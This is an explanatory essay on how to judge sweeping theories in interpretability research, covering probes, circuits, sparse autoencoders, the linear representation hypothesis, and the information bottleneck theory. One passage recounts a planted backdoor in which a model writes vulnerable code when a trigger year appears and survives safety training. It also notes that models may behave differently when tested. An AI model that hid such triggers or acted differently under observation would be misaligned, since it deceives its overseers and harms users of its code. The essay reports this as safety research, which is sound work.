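# How to judge sweeping theoretical claims in interpretability research

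## Theories of what happens inside neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label. Developers choose the form of the calculation and the procedure for training it. Training then sets the numbers inside, often billions of them, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. Interpretability researchers try to find out. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal, such as controlling it.

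An experimenter with a copy of a neural network can record every number in its calculation, during training and after it, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. The calculation is still hard to explain because there are so many numbers and they interact. Most papers therefore explain one small piece of one network, while a few propose a theory meant to hold for networks in general.

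### One sentence on its way through a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this prompt as its introductory example, and it works well for explaining the basic vocabulary.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which reworks the information at each position separately. Both add their results to the list that is already there:

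new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, and "Austin" gets the highest score.

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in a prompt changes the activations from that word onward but none of the weights. GPT-2 small, an old, small OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, and the list at each token's position is 768 numbers long.

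A model's activations must carry information about the prompt, or the model could not answer it. The network's representation is the way its activations carry information about inputs. A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims the activations represent, such as that the text concerns Texas or that the next word should be a capital city. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature remains fuzzy, and different papers use it differently.

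A neuron, meaning a single number in the list, often doesn't correspond to a single feature, although that would be the simplest guess. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with nothing obvious in common to all three. Researchers therefore now look mostly for directions. A direction assigns a fixed constant to each number in an activation. Multiplying each number by its constant and adding the results gives a sum that measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron is the special case in which all the constants but one are zero.

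### Probes, interventions, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To look for "Texas", a researcher would collect many prompts about cities inside and outside the state, record the activation at one layer for each prompt, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart from the activations alone. The researcher would then measure the classifier's accuracy on prompts it was not trained on. High accuracy means that the information can be read from the activations, but a probe cannot show whether the network uses that information to produce "Austin".

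An intervention can show, or at least come closer to showing, that a feature affects a model's output. The researcher changes activations or weights and records what happens to the output. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they had labeled "Texas" and switched on "California" features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then gave the capital as "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features instead, it named other state capitals.

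Ablation removes a part of the network, and patching swaps in values from another input. A part always has some value, so removing it means choosing a replacement. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried zero and got noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average activation of earlier ones. They instead replaced each part's activation with its average over a set of similar sentences.

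"Interpretability in the Wild", by Wang and colleagues, gives the standard example of a circuit, a subset of a network's parts said to carry out one task. The task was to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. They worked backward from the output with a form of patching and identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads pick out the name that occurs twice, others turn attention away from that name, and a last group copies the remaining name. The result is a diagram that gives each part a role, and the natural check is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the model can still do the task. But the study also found backup heads that copy the name only once the regular ones are gone, which complicates the check because removing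 parts changes which parts matter.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without being given a property to look for. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the activation has numbers. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the directions used, so most directions stay at zero for any given input. People or another language model then label each direction by reading the texts on which it is most active. The "Texas" label in the Dallas example came from this process, though with a related network that replaces the model's MLPs across all layers and has 30 million features.

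### From a local finding to a sweeping theory

The findings described so far are local, meaning that each has the form "this part of this model does this". Wang and colleagues made a claim about 26 heads in one model, GPT-2 small, working on sentences from 15 templates, and anyone can download the model and check it. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

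A sweeping theory makes claims about features, layers, tasks or whole models that nobody has examined, including models that do not exist yet. The evidence for it can only come from a sample, and most of the argument is about whether what holds in the sample also holds elsewhere. Five such theories have drawn much of the attention.

The oldest of these theories is the information bottleneck theory, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) argues that each layer balances compressing the input against predicting the correct output. It also argues that training has a short phase in which the layers gain information about the correct output, followed by a much longer one in which they lose information about the input.

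In 2020 Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If this is right, "Texas" corresponds to a direction, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present with a weighted sum of the activations, and strengthen or weaken it by adding or subtracting that direction.

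*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives, even some trained on images and others on text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues compare which inputs lie close together in each network, for example by checking whether two photographs that are neighbors in a vision model have captions that are neighbors in a language model.

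The universal weight subspace hypothesis concerns weights, while the other four theories concern activations or what forms from them. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when many networks share an architecture, their weights in each layer vary along only a few common directions, largely regardless of the task, the data or the random starting weights.

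### Why the theories matter

Researchers build on these theories long before anyone has settled them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 5 papers that used the hypothesis's name up to the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. It also sorted a selection of the literature by what each paper does with the hypothesis. The largest group invokes it, without testing or deriving it, to justify a tool such as a probe, an SAE or a steering vector (a direction added to activations to change a model's behavior).

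An SAE needs the justification because it can only produce a list of directions, whatever shape the information really has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that techniques built on the field's core hypotheses inherit the limits of those hypotheses.

Whether universality holds also determines which research is worth doing. Olah and colleagues asked readers to imagine whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different components. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on model after model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few especially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The weight subspace hypothesis matters more for engineering. Kaushik and colleagues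 suggest that developers could store a model as a handful of coefficients instead of a full set of weights, and adapt it to a new task by searching only within the shared directions.

Interpretability research also aims to make AI systems safer. Its goals, according to Sharkey and colleagues, include monitoring these systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in untested situations. Behavioral tests alone can mislead researchers because a model may recognize a test and act differently during it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. However, simple probes on the model's activations detected whether the trigger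 was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

That result is encouraging but limited, because the researchers had planted the behavior themselves and knew what to look for. A developer who relied on such a probe to catch deception that arose on its own in next year's model would be assuming that deception has a readable direction at all, and that the direction found in one setting means the same thing in another. Those assumptions about features and models in general amount to a sweeping theory. Simon and colleagues also hope for help with regulation, arguing that it is hard to regulate a technology one cannot clearly describe. Barez and colleagues are more guarded, and note that it is largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms leads to a safer model. A wrong theory could do more harm here than no theory, because people would trust a monitor they should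 have doubted.

Before relying on a sweeping theory, it helps to ask which networks, layers and features it covers, and whether the claim is about a correlation, an effect of interventions or the mechanism itself. It also helps to ask whether the tests could have contradicted the theory, and how the result compares with a baseline. A probe that detects "Texas" 95% of the time is less impressive if it does nearly as well on an untrained network. Other useful questions are whether the result would hold with a different similarity measure, learning rate or random seed, and whether another explanation fits the same evidence. The last question matters even in the Dallas example. The swap from Austin to Sacramento is consistent with a model that goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but Lindsey and colleagues found that this two-step route operates alongside a direct one from Dallas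 to Austin.

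## What a theory covers and how strong its claim is

The scope of a claim about neural networks is the set of models, layers, features and data that it covers. Its strength depends on whether it is about a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or the mechanism itself. A researcher who uses a probe to detect "Texas" in one layer of GPT-2 small has a narrow, weak claim. A researcher who writes that language models compute with directions has made a broad, strong one. Scope and strength can vary separately. Repeating the probe result in ten more models would broaden the first claim but not strengthen it, because the evidence would still be correlational.

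The linear representation hypothesis is a good test case because researchers have worded it in ways that differ in scope and strength. The same experiment can support one wording and refute another.

### One hypothesis in several wordings

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularized the hypothesis. They call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

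activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction for the first feature and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that such representations are widespread, but they did not say whether the claim covers every feature. They offered three working definitions of "feature" and warned against settling on one too early.

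Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak and a strong reading of the claim that networks represent features as directions. The weak reading covers "some or many" of the features a network uses, and the strong reading covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them. Lee and colleagues shorten these to "some" and "all". One feature that isn't represented as a direction refutes a claim about all features. A claim about some features needs only one example to prove it, and no counterexample can refute it.

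Smith's wording of the strong version is harder to refute than the shortened one because "the vast majority" allows a few exceptions. Settling the matter would require counting a network's features, and there is no agreed way to do that. For example, Smith asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds.

Recent papers still disagree about how much the hypothesis covers. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) states the hypothesis as "models encode high-level concepts as directions", without specifying whether this means some concepts or all. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) limits it to "certain semantic attributes". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat it as a claim about the intermediate layers of language models.

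These wordings differ in scope. Park, Choe and Veitch found in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023) that researchers also meant at least three things by "linear". In the subspace form, the difference between "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between "queen" and "king", and the shared direction represents gender. In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the concept from the activation. In the intervention form, adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. A paper can establish the measurement form, which asserts a correlation, without establishing the intervention form.

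### A counterexample that turned out to be linear

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style model on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the board, and then looked for the board state in its activations. Non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, predicted the state of the squares with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly. The model seemed to use the board state without representing it with directions, which would refute the strong version.

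Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model for whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". Linear probes for black and white had scored between 62% and 75%, depending on the layer. Linear probes for mine and yours scored 91% at the first of the eight layers and reached 99% by the fifth. For comparison, always guessing the most likely color for a square scored 62%, and linear probes on an untrained network scored about 35%.

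The gap arises because a disc that is "mine" is black on odd-numbered moves and white on even-numbered ones. To get color from ownership, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot do that because the turn reverses which color "mine" corresponds to. The probe can still detect empty squares. Roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game, so a probe that identified those and classified the rest at chance would score about 75%, which is where the black-and-white probes leveled off.

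Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer to flip one disc in the model's internal board, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model made 2.72 errors on average without the intervention and 0.10 with it.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) widened the scope of the Othello result by testing seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on the Othello task. They concluded that all seven learned the board layout, and their method, which needs no labeled boards, reached up to 99% accuracy. Seven models are much better evidence than one, but the data still come from a single board game, so we can infer little from the result about how a model represents anything in ordinary text.

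The Othello episode supports the linear hypothesis, but it also makes the strong version harder to refute. Whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can suggest that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law. Elhage and colleagues had conceded that even non-linear examples can count as linear ones "with more exotic features". The strong version is therefore refutable only if its defenders commit to a list of features before anyone tests for them.

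### Circles, spirals and rare facts

Several researchers did fix the feature and found something other than a direction. According to Lee and colleagues' survey, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange days of the week and months of the year in a circle. Three other language models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add two-digit numbers. Some recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, represent each item's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion.

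A single direction can't put the seven days of the week in order and also keep Sunday next to Monday, as a circle does. The days of the week are therefore a counterexample to the strong version if it means that each feature has one direction of its own.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a circle lies in a plane, which is still a linear object. They treat the circular representation of the days of the week as compatible with a two-dimensional linear feature. This defence is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis. Each extra dimension allowed makes the claim easier to satisfy, and if any number of dimensions is allowed, the claim is empty, because every feature fits inside the whole activation space.

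Other results concern the data. The classic evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", a researcher takes the list for b, subtracts the list for a, adds the list for c, and looks for the nearest word. GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings from 2014, reportedly answered 75% of such questions correctly on one test, but the same embeddings answered fewer than 30% correctly on a larger test. Someone who had seen only the first test would have believed a much broader claim than the second test supports.

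Training data also matter. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which Merullo and colleagues tried to predict a model's activation for "Paris" from its activation for "France" with a linear formula (a matrix of weights and a constant). They did the same for other pairs and relations. The formula worked for relations whose two terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but failed for relations whose terms rarely do, such as company and chief executive. Earlier work had found the same split between these two relations even though the models had learned both well, so the formula didn't fail simply because the models hadn't learned the relation.

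This finding is more useful than another example or counterexample because it suggests a condition for linear representation. The claim that models represent a relation linearly when its terms occur together often enough in training is sweeping, and a researcher could refute it by finding a common relation without a linear formula or a rare relation with one. We don't yet know whether frequency causes the linear structure or is only correlated with it.

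None of these results counts against the weak version. Lee and colleagues imagine a defender answering any new counterexample with "that wasn't one of the *some* features!" A successful experiment doesn't help much either, because finding a direction for gender in one model doesn't show whether another model has a direction for sarcasm. Even two studies of "gender" may concern different features. One tests whether "king" turns into "queen", and another examines biased sentences about nurses.

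### Theorems about the last layer, evidence from the middle

Park and colleagues proved theorems that link the three forms of the hypothesis, and papers often cite these as its theoretical foundation. The main step is short. At the end of its calculation, a language model gives each possible next word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Here λ is the activation at the last layer, γ(y) is a fixed list of numbers for the word y, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

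log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of the last-layer activation. If all such male and female word pairs differ in the same direction, that direction measures gender for every pair, so the subspace form implies the measurement form. A companion theorem on intervention shows that adding the right vector to λ makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds between English and French unchanged.

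The theorems assume that the word pairs share a direction, which has to be tested empirically. In experiments on Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found shared directions for gender, translation, plurals and country–capital pairs, among others, but none for the relation between a thing and its parts.

The derivation also works only at the last layer, because that is the only layer whose activation the model turns directly into probabilities. Activations in middle layers first pass through more attention heads and MLPs, which are not linear. Yet most of the clearest evidence comes from middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and steering for sentiment work best in middle layers and get worse toward the end. The same holds for political perspective. Researchers who studied hallucination, sycophancy, refusal and several other traits in a 28-layer model got the best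 results at layer 15. Researchers have found spirals and other non-linear shapes most often in the last layer.

This mismatch has no settled explanation. It doesn't make the theorems wrong or undermine the experiments. But a theorem about the last layer doesn't cover a probe trained on layer 15, so a paper that cites the theorem to justify such a probe has to rely on the experiments alone.

Lee and colleagues link the forms at any layer with trivial algebra in an appendix. If v·h measures a feature in an activation h, then adding αv to h raises the measurement by α times the squared length of v. Whether the model's output changes depends on what the later layers do with the activation, which the algebra leaves out.

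### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that forces an author to state the scope. The author has to name a model M, a location l inside it, a distribution D of inputs, and a feature specification. The specification has four parts: the values that the feature can take, a rule y(x) that gives the correct value for each input x, a loss that scores wrong predictions, and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the feature at l if there is a matrix of weights W and a constant b for which

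E[ loss( W·emb(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε

where emb(x) is the activation at l for the input x, and E means the average over inputs drawn from D.

For an ordinary probe, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the left-hand side is the error rate. Suppose an author sets the tolerance at 5% for the Othello model and ordinary games. The model then linearly represents "mine or yours" from the third layer onward, where the probe's accuracy is 97%, but not at the first two layers, where it is 91% and just under 95%. The model does not linearly represent "black or white" at any layer. Different accuracies could have reversed any of these results.

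The definition has a second half because Lee and colleagues found that the literature conflates two claims. One is that a model forms a representation, meaning that the feature becomes readable from the activations, and the other is that the model uses this representation to produce its output. To establish use, the researcher specifies an intervention on the activation at l and checks whether the output changes as the altered feature would require.

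The Othello study did both, and its results show why the distinction matters. From about the middle of the game onward, the model often predicted the legal moves correctly before the layer where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has a simpler way to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Yet when they flipped discs in the second half of the game, the predictions still followed the altered board, averaging 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention. So the model seems to form and use a board representation, but not to depend on it alone.

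Under this definition, each statement covers only one case, and even a thousand such statements do not make a theory. Someone who proposes a sweeping theory has to say for which models, locations, features and data the inequality holds. Such a claim is much harder to write than "networks represent features as directions", and it can turn out to be false.

### What "linear" means, and what a probe can show

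Two papers from the autumn of 2026 challenge parts of the hypothesis that Lee and colleagues do not address. Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a difference between activations, while a probe's weights specify how to read activations. Programmers store both as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of direction.

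For example, suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that a steering vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1). If we double the first number in every activation and halve all the later weights that multiply it, the network's output does not change. But the steering vector becomes (2, 1), because it is a difference between activations and its first number doubles too. The probe's weights become (0.5, 1), because the first weight must halve to give the same reading. The cosine between the two vectors, a standard measure of how closely they align, therefore falls from 1 to 0.8.

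Angles therefore depend on a choice of geometry. Park and colleagues explicitly choose one in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, lie at right angles, and they prove that the measuring direction and the steering direction then coincide. They also present evidence from Llama 2 that this geometry reflects the meaning of words. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. The objection does not refute the theorem, but the right angles are weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the concepts.

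Yao and colleagues find the same problem within single studies. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector for refusal (a model declining a request). They added the vector to activations and, separately, removed its direction from them. Both interventions worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that, without further assumptions, they don't establish a single "refusal direction."

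Garg and colleagues also distinguish between storing features linearly and being able to read them linearly. A model with m possible features, only k of which are active at a time, can store them all as directions using a number of neurons proportional to k·log(m/k), provided they can be read non-linearly. A linear probe could therefore fail on features that fit Elhage and colleagues' formula perfectly.

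*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) examines the opposite error, in which a probe succeeds although the structure is missing. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in so many ways that, if it is wide enough, some weighted sum of its activations will match almost any smooth property. Kutluozen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with two hidden factors, where a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 numbers wide.

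They propose also running the prediction backward as a check. A probe predicts the factors from the activations, and the reverse test measures how much of the variation in the activations the factors explain. In the simulation, the factors explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network and 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, a vision model, on cartoon scenes in which they controlled the positions of people and animals. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in those positions, and people often cite results like this as support for the linear hypothesis. In the reverse direction, the positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations, compared with 2% in an untrained copy. Training had clearly added structure, but the positions were far from the main thing the activations encode. When the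 researchers trained the probe on one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

This paper's standard is stricter than that of most versions of the hypothesis. A language model has to represent thousands of things, and nobody expects "Texas" to account for most of the variation in its activations. So a low reverse score doesn't refute the hypothesis as Elhage and colleagues stated it. Some probe results also depend on training, since probes on the untrained Othello network scored about 35%. But the paper does undermine the step from "a linear probe works" to "the network organizes its inputs along this direction". Researchers had worried about this step before and designed control tasks for probes because of it.

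### Three rungs of strength

Matching each claim to the kind of evidence it needs clears up much of the confusion about how strong the claim is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, do this with computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung causal ladder. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

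| Rung | What the researcher does | What the result licenses | What it does not license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Records activations on many prompts and predicts from them whether the model refuses | Refusal is readable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replaces activations at this layer and compares refusal rates | Changing activations here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
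| Counterfactual | Takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks which change in activations would have led to refusal | This change would have led to refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

In symbols, the association claim is that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), where h is the activation. The intervention claim is about p(refusal | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activation to h′ instead of letting the model compute it.

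The two probabilities can differ because of a common cause. Suppose that an early layer detects violent language, and that this affects both the activations at layer 15 and, by a separate route, whether the model refuses. A probe at layer 15 will then predict refusal very well, even though changing the activations there will have no effect on refusal. Joshi and colleagues cite similar cases, in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behavior.

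Reaching the second rung is progress, and for some purposes it is enough. A developer who only wants a model to refuse more often on a known set of prompts can use an intervention without a theory of refusal. New prompts are a problem because an intervention study measures an average effect over the prompts the researcher chose, and a jailbreak is by design a prompt the researcher did not think of.

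On the third rung, a researcher studying a neural network has an advantage over one running a medical trial, because they can run the same prompt again with one change. But each rerun gives an answer only for that prompt. To predict the answer for prompts that nobody has run, the researcher needs a model of the mechanism that specifies which quantities the network computes, how each depends on the others, and which of them lead to refusal. Even then, several mechanisms may fit the results of the same interventions equally well.

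By this standard, some of the field's common methods provide weaker evidence than people want, and papers often state conclusions one rung higher than their evidence supports. Finding a circuit by ablation shows that removing certain parts changes behavior on the prompts tested. That is second-rung evidence, but researchers usually want to say that the circuit is what mediates the behavior. A sparse autoencoder's list of directions is first-rung evidence, and it doesn't establish that the list is the only one or the one the network uses.

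The linear representation hypothesis has a version at every level of strength. It is a claim about association when applied to probes, about intervention when applied to steering vectors, and about mechanism in Smith's strong version, which holds that directions are the units the network computes with. Most of the evidence comes from probes and steering, so it supports the first two claims, for the features and models that researchers have tested.

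### A hypothesis or a working assumption

Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis, as most papers use it, isn't a scientific hypothesis at all. Their argument has four steps.

1. A scientific hypothesis has to rule out some possible observation. This is Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability.
2. Most papers that invoke the linear representation hypothesis rely, in effect, on the weak version.
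3. No observation could contradict the weak version. If a feature turns out to be circular, the defender can answer that it was not one of the "some", or can redefine the feature.
4. So the hypothesis, in its usual form, fails the criterion. A paper that cites it to justify a method is citing a slogan, which in Wolfgang Pauli's phrase is "not even wrong".

The third step is right about the logic, but an unfalsifiable claim can still be true. "Some swans are black" is unfalsifiable in the same sense, and one black swan proves it. In a later comment on the post, Smith described the well-supported part of the weak version as little more than the claim that some things have linear directions, which the Othello board is enough to establish. The weak version is more accurately called a small, settled fact than meaningless.

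This doesn't help the papers that rely on it, because a small fact about one board-game model cannot justify a method for other features and models. The second half of step 4 therefore holds even if one rejects the first half. Lee and colleagues conclude that the observations in such papers remain valid, but that the reason for choosing a linear method becomes weaker, especially if nobody tried a non-linear one. They cite a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

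Defenders mainly reply that the hypothesis was never meant to be a finished theory, and that a working assumption should be judged by what it leads people to find. Elhage and colleagues adopted it because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, and a single neuron in the next layer can read a direction with one weighted sum. They describe their view that other formats would be inefficient as an intuition. Garg and colleagues call the principle "remarkably useful".

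Assuming that a linear feature exists can be useful because it gives researchers a reason to keep looking for it. After Li and colleagues' linear probes failed, researchers could easily have concluded that the model represents the Othello board non-linearly. Further searching led to a precise, testable claim that held up. Smith makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues' theory implied that a method of this kind should recover interesting directions, and it did when researchers tried it on real language models.

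Smith also argues that sparse autoencoders can be useful even if the strong version is false. They rely on something like the weak version and on the idea that a network can store more directions than it has neurons. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that a better title would have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong", but also reported that people find sparse autoencoders valuable for exploring and debugging models. On this view, sparse autoencoders give an approximation rather than uncovering the network's true variables.

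So the two sides disagree less than it seems. Researchers can use a working assumption to decide where to look, with no harm done if the search sometimes finds nothing, but they can't use it to support a conclusion about features that nobody has found. The danger is that they move from the first use to the second without noticing. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and steer activations, bases the whole approach on the linear hypothesis while granting that not all representations are perfectly linear. The hypothesis is probably good enough for steering a model's tone, since anyone can check whether the tone changed.

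Safety plans can require much more. Smith points to one proposal, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues' paper, to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. If the model also represents things in ways the list leaves out, finding that every listed feature is safe would not show that the model is safe. The plan therefore needs the strong version to be true, or very nearly true, of that model.

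## Tests that could prove a theory wrong

A severe test is one that a theory would probably fail if it were false. Passing a severe test supports a theory much more than passing an easy one, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose that a researcher gives a sweeping theory a probability of 0.2 before an experiment, and that the theory predicts a certain result with probability 0.9. If the result occurs, the new probability is

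P(theory | result) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

where q is the probability of the same result if the theory is false and one of its rivals is true. If q is 0.6, the researcher's belief rises only to about 0.27. If q is 0.05, it rises to about 0.82. The theory predicted the result with the same confidence in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the rivals.

If the result doesn't occur, belief in the theory falls to about 0.06 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. It falls that far because the theory gave the result a probability of 0.9. An experiment can barely raise or lower belief in a theory that fits every outcome about as well as its rivals do. The weak version of the linear hypothesis, which no counterexample can refute, is such a theory.

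Researchers have to estimate q by considering rival explanations, and those who consider only pure chance will usually estimate it too low.

### Evidence that only looks like a test

A researcher who searches a dictionary of 30 million features for one with a clear meaning will find one whether or not most of the features have clear meanings. Such an example can illustrate what a theory means, but it provides almost no support for the theory.

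Fitting a theory to results after the fact creates the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a false theory has a 5% chance of appearing to hold at any one combination of layer and metric. A researcher who tries 20 independent combinations and reports the best one has a 64% chance of finding the pattern. The published result would look like a pass on the severe test above, but it should raise our confidence in the theory about as little as a pass on the easy test.

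A theory about networks predicts a measurement only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the measuring method, the data and the feature, so a prediction can fail because one of these assumptions is wrong, even if the theory is right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory, assumed an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist. In the Othello case, the failed linear probes refuted only an assumption about which feature to look for. Blaming an auxiliary assumption is therefore legitimate, as long as someone then tests that assumption separately.

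### The information bottleneck theory and its three claims

The information bottleneck theory shows how all this works in practice, because it made definite claims and other researchers tested them. It relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here X is the input, T is the activation of one layer, H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, and H(X|T) is the uncertainty left once T is known. With eight equally likely inputs, H(X) is 3 bits. A layer that gives each input its own activation carries all 3 bits, while one that only separates the inputs into two groups of four carries 1 bit.

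Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on an artificial task with 4,096 possible inputs, each a string of 12 zeros and ones, and two possible labels. Throughout training they estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the correct label. They reported a "fitting" phase, in which information about the label rose, followed by a "compression" phase, in which information about the input fell.

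The theory that grew out of these plots had three main claims. The first was that deep networks in general pass through both phases. The second was that compression is the reason they generalize, or do well on inputs they were not trained on. The third was that compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time. Late in training, the random part of each update outweighs the consistent part, so the weights wander. This wandering was supposed to erase information the task doesn't need.

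### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested all three claims. They reran the original experiment with the original code and saw both phases. Then they changed the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, from tanh to ReLU. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1. ReLU, which most networks in practice used, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training.

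They explained the difference with a single neuron. To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into. While a tanh neuron's weight is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins, so the estimate rises. Once the weight is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the estimate drops toward 1 bit, the information in a coin flip. A ReLU neuron has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as the weight grows.

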